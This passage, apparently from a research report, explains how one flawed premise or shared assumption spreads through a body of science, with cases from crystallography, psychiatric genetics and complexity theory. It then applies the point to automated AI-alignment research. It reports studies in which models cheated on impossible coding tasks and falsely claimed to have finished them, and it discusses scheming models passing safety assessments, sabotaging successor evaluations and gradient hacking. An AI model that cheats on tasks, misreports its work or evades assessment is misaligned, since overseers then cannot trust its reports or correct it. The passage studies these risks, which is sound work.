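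An agent can also make an early mistake in the research question itself. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designed and ran psychology studies with human participants. The researchers observed that conceptual errors in the hypothesis or method persisted through repeated checks, and that explicit error-checking seldom reversed them. They compare this to anchoring, the human tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. They do not report how many such errors occurred, but several of the researchers work for the company that developed the system, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

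The system collected data from 288 people for its first study, on visual memory and the mental rotation of objects, then used the same data for its other two studies, so any fault in the data would affect all three. The third study needed 566 participants by its own calculation, but only 277 people had provided usable data. It reported negligible relationships between memory precision and wider spatial ability, which a later agent might wrongly take as firm evidence that no relationship exists.

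Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times and reached the same broad conclusions each time. They started each rerun after the system had chosen its research question, so they tested whether the later stages were consistent. The reruns could not reveal a mistake in the question, where the team had found errors hardest to remove.

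## Research programs that rested on one flawed finding

Research agents are too new to show how one false premise affects a field over many years. Human science has a longer record, and a few cases are documented well enough to trace a single error from its source into the work that relied on it.

### A sign error in a protein laboratory

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, and Christopher Roth published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein that moves fatty molecules across the cell membrane. The paper attracted wide attention because membrane proteins are hard to crystallise and MsbA is related to a human protein that pumps drugs out of cancer cells. Over the next four years Chang's group published four more structures, two of MsbA from other bacteria and two of another transporter, EmrE.

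Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal and infer its molecular structure from the resulting pattern of spots. The spots come in pairs that differ slightly in brightness, and these differences distinguish a structure from its mirror image. Chang and colleagues explained in their 2006 retraction that an in-house program had swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. The group had therefore built its models to fit a mirror-image map.

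Sharper data would have revealed that the first MsbA structure was a mirror image of the real protein. The spiral segments of a protein normally twist to the right, and in a mirror image they twist to the left, but the map was so blurred that they looked like plain rods. The group's fitting method also gave acceptable scores to the wrong models. Each new dataset went through the same program, so the later structures repeated the mistake and could not serve as a check on the first.

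The error lasted five years. In September 2006, Dawson and Locher's *Structure of a bacterial multidrug ABC transporter* described a related protein from another bacterium in finer detail, and its parts were arranged differently from those in Chang's structures. Chang looked for the reason, found the swapped data and retracted all five papers. The raw measurements were sound, and in 2007 his group published corrected structures of both proteins.

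Work outside Chang's laboratory was harder to repair. Greg Miller reported in *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006) that 364 publications had cited the 2001 paper. Many probably mentioned it only in passing, but some researchers had used the structure as a template for models of the human drug pump, and retracting Chang's papers did not correct those models. David Clarke, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, told Miller that his team had struggled to persuade journals to accept experiments that contradicted the structure. So some evidence against the structure existed before 2006, but reviewers trusted the structure more.

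### A gene for depression

The serotonin transporter is a protein that clears serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells, and many antidepressants block it. A stretch of DNA next to the transporter's gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version. In 1996 researchers reported links between the short version and both anxiety and mood disorders. Caspi, Sugden and colleagues then followed 847 young New Zealanders and reported in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (2003) that stress seemed more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. Among people with four or more stressful events in five years, 33% of those with at least one short copy became depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies.

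At least 450 papers on this gene alone followed, according to Ed Yong's *A Waste of 1,000 Research Papers* (2019). Some researchers tested the link again, while others assumed it was real and studied how it worked, for example by scanning carriers' brains as they looked at frightened faces. The tests gave conflicting results. Risch, Herrell and colleagues (2009) combined 14 studies and found no effect of the gene, alone or with stress. Two years later, Karg, Burmeister and colleagues combined 54 studies using broader criteria and found strong support for the link with stress.

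Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) largely settled the question in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*. They tested the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the famous variants affected depression, directly or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes nobody had singled out.

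Defenders of the original finding object that large surveys measure stress and depression crudely, whereas Caspi and colleagues interviewed people carefully. Crude measurement does make an effect look smaller, but even Border and colleagues' smallest sample was 73 times as large as the New Zealand one, so the measurements would have to be very poor to hide an effect as large as the one reported in 2003.

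The false premise lasted 23 years partly because small studies could keep producing apparent support. A researcher could look at men or women separately, at childhood or recent stress, and at several definitions of depression. Someone who tests ten independent combinations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect". Most papers that relied on the link remain in the literature without a notice, because journals seldom retract honest work that turns out to be wrong. Not all of their results are false. A brain-scanning study may have measured a real difference between carriers, but the difference no longer explains how the gene causes depression.

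### Three mathematics papers with one step in common

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used. The three withdrawals therefore resulted from one mistake that spread to the dependent papers.

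The error was found far sooner than Chang's, although the model had probably made it at least 19 days before the withdrawal, since one of the manuscripts is dated 18 September. OpenAI also knew, or quickly worked out, which papers used the faulty construction, and it withdrew them together.

Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of how many are wrong because it counts only errors that somebody has found. All three lacked a computer-checkable proof, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out, and so do more than half of the papers in the collection.

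### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the same month, theoretical computer science lost a premise on which far more work depended, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH states that for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

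Researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to argue that other problems are hard. A typical proof gives a procedure, called a reduction, for turning any 3-SAT puzzle into an instance of the other problem. A fast method for the other problem would then also solve 3-SAT quickly, contradicting ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such results at "hundreds if not thousands".

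On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the algorithm disproves the 27-year-old exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

The theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) are still correct, because each one has the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". But they no longer give a reason to believe that the problem is hard. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the consequences of ETH do not become false just because ETH is false.

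Sometimes refuting a premise also refutes the conclusions that rest on it. Bill Gasarch describes two such cases in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Researchers had conjectured that no method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, could improve on n² steps by a fixed power, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. Between 15 and 20 other problems have reductions to and from 3SUM, so a faster method for 3SUM gives a faster method for all of them, and every claim that one of these problems needs n² steps is now false. The same happened to a similar group of problems about shortest paths. The direction of the reductions therefore determines whether losing a premise refutes a conclusion or leaves it unsupported.

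Because the theorems state their premise, researchers could start repairing them almost at once. By 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Pasin Manurangsi had revised one paper to use a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues then worked out a general repair, replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH rules out any method for 3-SAT whose exponent is n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. OpenAI's exponent is smaller than n but eventually larger than n^0.99, so its method does not contradict SH.

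The repair uses the old reductions unchanged. For example, planar 3-SAT is a version of the puzzle that can be drawn without crossing lines, and the standard reduction turns an ordinary puzzle of size s into a planar one of size about s². A method that solved planar puzzles of size n in 2^(n^0.49) steps would therefore solve ordinary puzzles in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which would contradict SH. The table lists some of the results, with each number of steps given as an exponent of 2.

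| Problem | ETH ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than | SH still rules out, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | n | n^0.99 |
| Planar 3-SAT with n variables | √n | n^0.49 |
| Placing guards to watch a terrain with n corners | n^(1/3) | n^0.33 |
| k × k Clique (choosing one node from each row of a grid so that all are linked) | k log k | k^0.99 |

The last row shows a result that the repair cannot recover. SH cannot distinguish k from k log k, so under SH a method with exponent k for k × k Clique is possible again. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the finer distinctions from a different assumption, about how the difficulty of finding k mutually linked nodes in a network grows with k. Six of his seven new bounds match the old ones apart from an added technical condition. Other questions have reopened. *Inapproximability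 of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) concerns the shortest network that connects a set of points. Its lower bounds would have matched the best known methods under a stronger form of ETH, but they only nearly match under the weaker replacement.

Hardly any of this affects practical computing. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

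### Declared and undeclared premises

Researchers who relied on ETH stated it as an assumption in their theorems. Anyone can find the affected results by searching for the name, and can see from each proof how the result depends on it. Researchers who relied on Chang's structure were less explicit. They cited it, but citations are only a rough guide to what a paper relies on. The error was in a program used to produce the structure, which those researchers had no reason to know about.

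The group could have named the program and its version in each paper, even though nobody knew of the data swap. Once one structure proved wrong, a reader could then have seen that the other four shared the fault.

A premise can be openly declared and still be poorly tested. Two years before ETH was refuted, Gasarch drafted a list of reasons to believe it. One was that many people had worked on 3-SAT without finding a faster method, and another was his own opinion. The hundreds of theorems that used ETH added little further reason to believe it, because deriving a problem's hardness from ETH tests ETH only if somebody then tries to solve that problem quickly and succeeds. Declaring the premise therefore did little to speed the discovery that it was false, though it made the damage much easier to repair.

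An empirical result can also state its premise as a condition. In the running example, R4 could report that the model is honest if R1's labels are right. If R1 were later withdrawn, a reader would know at once that R4 had lost its support. The condition is less exact than in mathematics because R4 also depends on assumptions about sampling, software and the meaning of honesty that its author may not think to list.

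### How a claim turns into a fact

Papers that repeat a finding tend to drop the conditions attached to it. Steven Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that the muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them.

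Greenberg mapped 242 papers on the subject and the 675 citations between them that addressed the claim. Papers whose data supported it received 94% of the citations to the early experiments, while six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding data, and some cited an earlier hypothesis as if it were an established result. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications that used the claim to justify new research.

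Those 675 citations formed 220,553 chains that supported the claim. The number of chains can grow much faster than the number of citations. For example, if ten papers cite one original study, ten more cite all of those, and another ten cite all of the second group, there are only 210 citations but 1,000 routes from the latest papers back to the original. A reader who follows several routes may think the claim has a lot of support, even though every route ends at the same experiment.

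Evidence against a claim can disappear through selective publication as well as selective citation. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models selective publication. In the model, scientists test a claim repeatedly, and each published result raises or lowers the community's confidence until it is high enough to treat the claim as fact or low enough to drop it. Journals publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones, and readers do not allow for the missing ones.

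Suppose a claim is false, and tests of it give a false positive 5% of the time and would miss a real effect 20% of the time. A positive result should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A negative result should multiply them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A hundred tests produce about five positive results and 95 negative ones, which would reduce the odds to nearly zero. If journals publish all the positive results but only one in twenty of the negative ones, readers see about five of each, and the odds based on those results rise more than 400-fold.

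With these error rates, confidence in a false claim tends to rise if journals publish less than about 9% of negative results. Suppose the community starts undecided and accepts a claim as fact at 99.9% confidence. It will then accept roughly nine in ten false claims if journals publish 5% of negative results, and fewer than one in ten if they publish 20%. If flexible analysis raises the real false positive rate to 20% but readers still assume 5%, journals have to publish about 44% of negative results to keep confidence from rising.

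The model fits the serotonin case better than the protein case. Publishing more negative results would have weakened the claim about depression sooner. It would not have helped with Chang's structures, because every experiment that used the faulty program gave the same kind of wrong answer, and there were no negative results to publish.

### Citations after retraction

Many authors miss retractions, the clearest warnings in science that a premise is false. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites an estimate that retraction reduces a paper's citations by about 60% compared with unretracted papers. It also cites a count of 358 later citations, 92% of which treated the retracted work as legitimate. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a larger study of biomedical articles, by Hsiao and Schneider, in which only 5.4% of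 the passages that cited a retracted paper mentioned the retraction.

If the 60% and 5.4% figures applied to the same papers, a retracted paper would still receive about 38% as many unqualified citations as it would have without the retraction. This indicates harm only roughly, because some of those citations are background and journals retract some papers for plagiarism, which does not necessarily make their results false.

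*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a public index of research, listed 397 of them, and 53% of these had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. Of the 2,210 late citations, 637 went to a single paper, while the median paper had one. Citing authors could easily have found the warnings, since OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted.

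A paper can also inherit a retracted result by citing another paper that cites the retracted work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites work by Huang and colleagues that measured harm by distance in the citation network and found more harm to papers that cited the retracted work indirectly than to those that cited it directly. Authors who cite it indirectly are unlikely to see the retraction notice, because the retracted paper isn't in their reference lists.

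### What carries over to automated programs

The shared tool is the feature of these cases that applies most directly to automated research. Chang's group ran its faulty program on a handful of datasets over several years. If research agents shared a script with a similar fault, it could affect hundreds of results within days.

Dawson and Locher exposed Chang's error while working in another laboratory on another protein, without using his program to process their data. Such a discovery may be harder to reproduce in automated research, which has no such rival group unless its managers arrange for one. Agents that trust an early result may also dismiss conflicting evidence, as the journal reviewers did.

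Human motives apply less to automated research. A research agent has no reputation to protect, unlike a researcher who may have spent a career on the serotonin transporter and may need grants to continue. But a program can reward agents for positive findings, for instance through a leaderboard, and the company that runs it may want a particular answer.

Automated programs could largely avoid the publication bias in Nissen and colleagues' model. Software can record every experiment, including the failures, with almost no extra work, which would be equivalent to publishing all negative results. This works only if later agents read the failures and weigh them correctly, but the agents in the 936-agent experiment often concluded too much from a null result.

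Speed also helps with repairs. Chang's group needed months to publish corrected structures, and nobody will redo most of the 450 serotonin papers. An automated program could rerun many dependent experiments soon after it withdraws a premise, provided it kept the code, the data, and a record of which results depended on that premise. The OpenAI case is encouraging, although it involved only two dependent results and one layer of dependence.

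A program can also stop its agents from citing a withdrawn result, which a journal cannot do with its authors. The program has less control over what the underlying model learned in training. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* matched retracted papers against peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that about 12,229 were in it. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on peS2o could learn a false result without seeing the correction, and might then use it as background knowledge without citing anything. Other training data may include the retraction notices, and an agent can look up a paper's status, but only if it identifies the result as coming from a paper.

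Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, observes that mathematicians often know about mistakes in published papers but pass the corrections on by word of mouth instead of publishing them. A person in the field may hear that a lemma is wrong before building on it, whereas a research agent has only the published version. Agents can make up for some of this by checking papers themselves. Castillo-Ramirez had AI systems check a few dozen papers, and they reported mistakes in five, all of which proved real. In one of his own papers, an AI found a faulty proof that his co-author had noticed a few months earlier. That theorem still seems to hold, but some theorems in the other papers have counterexamples.

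## How shared assumptions make a body of results look stronger than it is

Counting results that share an assumption as separate support can make an overall assessment wrong even when most of the results behind it are sound. In the running example, R5 cites a training experiment (R3) and a second detector (R4), and both rely on R1's labels.

### Two lines of evidence from one test set

Suppose, as before, that each result has a 5% chance of containing a new mistake, and that either R3 or R4 would be enough to support R5. The calculations below leave out R5's own reasoning. An author who treated the two lines of evidence as independent would work out the chance that both fail like this:

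1. The training experiment needs R1, R2 and R3 to be sound, which has probability 0.95³ = 0.857. It fails with probability 0.143.
2. The second detector needs R1 and R4 to be sound, which has probability 0.95² = 0.9025. It fails with probability 0.0975.
3. Both fail with probability 0.143 × 0.0975 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

This treats R1 as if each line had its own set of labels that could go wrong separately. Counting R1 once gives a different answer:

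1. R1 is faulty with probability 0.05, and both lines then fail.
2. R1 is sound with probability 0.95. As in the earlier calculation, both lines then fail with probability 0.0975 × 0.05 = 0.0049.
3. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0049 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The real risk is about four times the apparent one, and more than 90% of it comes from R1. Adding more results based on the same labels widens the gap. With five detectors like R4's, the first method puts the chance that all five fail at one in 113,000, but the true chance is still 5%.

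Even a modest correlation between sources' errors can make it much more likely that they are all wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden scores that determine their answers, all 14 are wrong on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 67.

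*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured the effect with a real language model. The model read short memos about a fictional company and estimated its revenue. Bara combined up to 32 readings of the same memo as if they were independent. The 95% interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% with 32, because the interval had become much narrower while the estimate had hardly improved. When Bara combined 16 readings, each from a separate memo, the interval contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

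If the errors in any two reports have correlation ρ, then n reports are worth n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones. Readings of one memo share any error the memo contains, which gave a ρ of 0.33 in Bara's data. With that ρ, 32 readings would be worth 2.8 independent ones. But the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Including that tendency raises ρ to 0.81 and reduces the worth of the 32 readings to 1.2 independent ones.

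When two reports agree, a reader cannot reliably tell whether one copied the other or they are independent, because the reports may be identical either way. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. The reader should be 70% confident in the shared result if the second report copied the first, and 84% confident if they are independent. Bara tested a program that estimates the number of separate sources by grouping reports with similar wording. Changing the wording altered the estimate by 1.4 sources on average, while quadrupling the true number of sources altered it by only 0.04. The wording was deliberately artificial, so the test shows that such a program can mislead, but not how often it would in practice.

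### Ten papers and one theory

A shared test set is fairly easy to find because R3 and R4 can both be traced to one file, but a shared theory may not appear in any file. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers, the shared theory might be the persona selection model, which explains an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character the model learned to portray.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a new model is scheming. If the theory is right, each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely from a harmless model as from a scheming one. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass the tests as easily as a harmless one.

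| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if each paper's doubt is separate | Chance of scheming if all share one doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

The two columns agree for a single paper, so a reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong. The error appears only when somebody combines their results. More papers remove every doubt except whether the theory is right, so the chance of scheming never falls below 9.1%.

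Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal that they are dependent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are. Suppose two faults each independently have a 50% chance of occurring, and a third occurs whenever exactly one of the first two does. Knowing whether one fault occurred doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two together determine the third.

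### Why a false assessment could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that these conditions are likely in automated research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Their argument has four main premises.

Researchers have to judge alignment through proxies because they can't safely give an advanced model the means to cause a disaster and wait to see what it does. They use honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity, and then have to decide what the results imply about the model in real use. Research on making models more capable has less of this problem, because a benchmark score usually measures something closer to what the researchers want.

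Second, such judgements are hard to supervise because they have no clear criteria and people get them wrong in systematic ways. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Such judgements also arise in work that looks routine. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

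The third premise is that review leaves mostly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Only 26 errors remain, but 18 of them are subtle. Training can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for approved work may learn to make mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one hypothetical case, an agent testing a model names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model.

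Research agents share weights, training data and methods, so they are likely to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across models, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. Human reviewers also share biases.

If all four premises hold, an assessment could be badly wrong even without scheming. The first premise is hard to dispute, while the third has the least direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These tests show that models sometimes misreport their work, but the testers caught them, so the results don't measure how many errors of judgement get past a careful reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely the overall failure is.

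Many papers may also share a flawed measure. People now usually design the measures that agents try to improve, such as performance gap recovered, which is used when a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels. It is the fraction of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that the training closes. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws to be harder for people to spot in measures that agents design. Ten methods that improve the score on a flawed measure would look like ten successes, but all ten results would share its flaw, as R3 and R4 share R1's.

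### When each model helps to assess the next

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine repeats this process for each new model. People first establish that an initial model, Agent 0, is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then help produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 helps produce the evidence about Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that its predecessor can still do the research needed to assess it. Each assessment has to establish that the new model isn't scheming. If that model will do the next round of research, the assessment also has to establish that people can check its work well enough to rely on it.

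If each assessment independently had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a model, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be 18%. One wrong approval could also make later ones more likely. If the program mistakenly approved a scheming Agent 3 and used it to help assess Agent 4, that assessment would be exposed to sabotage as well as honest error.

If all ten assessments relied on one method that was either right for every model or wrong for every model, the overall chance of error would be only 2%, but any error would make all ten assessments wrong. A method can also stop working partway along the chain. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, an ability known as gradient hacking. Every paper that assumed models could not do this would lose its support at once. The method's success with earlier models would not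 predict this failure, because none of them had the ability.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes another way errors can pass between generations. A model that learned a false result from published research may later appear to confirm it when it is only repeating it. Jeannot calls replication by AI systems with the same underlying architecture an "echo" because it looks like an independent test but isn't one.

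Jeannot's essay makes an argument but doesn't measure any of this. It also overstates how reliable human science is. Jeannot writes that errors in human research are largely uncorrelated, because researchers have different equipment, training and incentives. But hundreds of papers on the serotonin transporter relied on the same false premise for 23 years. Neither Jeannot nor Bowkis and colleagues compare agents with human teams on the same research, so it is unclear how much worse automation makes the problem.

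### How much research fits this description

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers have to interpret their results but can test one another's interpretations with new experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little except think and argue. Carlsmith believes much alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

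On this view, agents good at empirical research could help with the rest. They could run many experiments on ways of supervising AI, and study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as biology. And the agents only need to match the best human experts, which makes their work easier to check than a superintelligent system's would be.

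Some evidence supports this optimism where the target is measurable. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. But Carlsmith accepts that judging whether a system is safe is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues therefore disagree less than they seem to. Carlsmith's optimism applies best to results like R2 and R3, while Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about R5. They would probably disagree about R1, where the agents could test their labels by experiment but would still need to decide what counts as a lie.

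A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. The reader had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger, about one millisecond and about ten. Both measurements were repeatable, but the reader believed that one of them measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. Repeating the experiment would never have revealed this. Carlsmith replied that others can test such an explanation once somebody suggests it, and the reader answered that this helps only if somebody does. A person can check an agent's report that ten papers share an assumption, but can't easily confirm that an agent that reports no shared assumptions has looked hard enough.

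One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper objected that people would trust AI research less, as many already do with AI-written code. Millions of AI papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. People may plausibly treat individual papers this way, but discounting every paper by the same amount doesn't solve the problem of a shared assumption. In the ten-paper example, suppose a wary reader lets each paper multiply the odds that the model is harmless by only 1.2, instead of 1.8. After ten papers, this reader would put the chance of scheming at 14%, which is more cautious than the correct 9.2%. After thirty, the reader's figure would be 0.4%, while the correct figure would still be 9.1%.

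Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, argued that more of the problem is measurable than the paper implies. Engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations they have tested and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The reader conceded that this doesn't help people combine correlated evidence, and that engineers can never be sure they have listed every relevant situation.

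A third reader compared the danger to the way banks priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks estimated how likely the loans were to fail together using data from years in which house prices had only risen. Better arithmetic on the same data would not have exposed the mistake. Similarly, if every model the agents have studied so far has been too weak to hide its aims, their data can't show how often honesty tests would fail together on a model that can hide them.

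### Proposed remedies

A Bayesian network shows the dependencies between claims as a diagram, with an arrow from each claim to those that depend on it. A table gives the probability of each claim for every combination of its premises being true or false. Some engineers propose using these networks in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. For the running example, a network with arrows from R1 to both R2 and R4 would give the correct figure of 5.5%. If the person building the network mistakenly gave R4 a separate set of labels, the network would give 1.4%.

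The network can therefore correct the arithmetic, but only for dependencies that somebody has already found. It also needs probabilities that may be little more than guesses. If the author put R1's chance of error at 1% instead of 5%, the chance that both lines of evidence fail would drop from 5.5% to 1.5%. Large networks need many such probabilities. A claim with ten true-or-false premises can need one for each of 1,024 combinations, although simplifying assumptions can reduce that number.

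*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Calculated confidence in that argument could fall towards zero as the case became more realistic. The argument needed every claim to be true and treated the claims as independent. Assuming independence usually makes such an argument look weaker than it is, because claims with a common cause tend to be true together. Where either of two lines of evidence would be enough, as with R3 and R4, the same assumption makes the case look stronger than it is.

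Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence people have to combine. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work that capture its findings. A second agent would see only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and developers could train the first agent to make those predictions more accurate. People would then have fewer papers to check and fewer dependencies to consider.

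Nobody appears to have tested this method yet. If R1's labels are wrong, the original papers wrongly conclude that the model is honest, and a condensed version scores well by leading the second agent to the same conclusion. The method would be more useful if the new work included fresh experiments, or if the second agent also had to predict which assumptions the original papers shared. Selecting a few existing papers instead would also leave people less to read, but they would have to trust the agent to choose the right ones.

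Breaking the assessment into smaller questions has a similar limit. In AI debate, for example, two agents argue and a person judges the specific point they disagree on. This works best when the answers combine by logic alone. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and somebody has to work out how the probabilities depend on one another. People aren't reliable at this either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies in which people mistook agreement between dependent sources for independent confirmation.

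Developers can at least test whether agents do it better. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents sets of correlated events and measuring how well the agents predict them. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) ran a related test on four models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, and told the models how strong the dependence was.

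How much confidence agreeing reports justify depends heavily on how correlated reports from the same source are. Starting from even odds, six reports that all agree justify 98% confidence if their errors are independent. That falls to 89% if reports from the same source have a correlation of 0.3, 83% if the correlation is 0.6, and 78% if each source's reports are exact copies.

Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, telling the model to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. When given it, they followed it in all 744 problems and were typically off by about 21 percentage points, because they ignored evidence they should have used. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction helped when the reports were copies and hurt when they were independent. A program that always applied such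 a rule would sometimes replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

The best models can therefore do the calculation when they are told how the evidence is related. Research agents seldom have that information, and they may believe false claims about it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models gave much less weight to exact repetitions, but that a message's claimed source affected its weight even when nothing confirmed the claim. An agent writing R5 might discount a repeated paragraph but miss the link between R3 and R4.

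## Checking a result by deriving it again independently

A research program can check a result by having a second agent derive it without seeing the first answer. If the answers match, they are either both right or both wrong, so the value of a match depends on how often separate attempts produce the same wrong answer. Software engineers have studied this question since the 1980s, because some safety-critical systems run several separately written versions of the same software.

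### Voting among separate versions

In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague at UCLA proposed in the 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. All the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. A fault in one version does not change the result as long as most of the others are right.

Suppose three versions each fail on a fraction p of inputs, and their failures are independent. The vote fails if at least two versions fail:

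1. Two particular versions fail while the third works with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, which gives 3p²(1 − p).
2. All three fail with probability p³.
3. The total is 3p² − 2p³.

If each version fails 5% of the time, the vote fails 0.7% of the time, a sevenfold improvement. If each fails 1% of the time, the vote fails 0.03% of the time, a 34-fold improvement. Voting increases the failure rate if each version fails more than half the time.

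### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities on opposite sides of the United States each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

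Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

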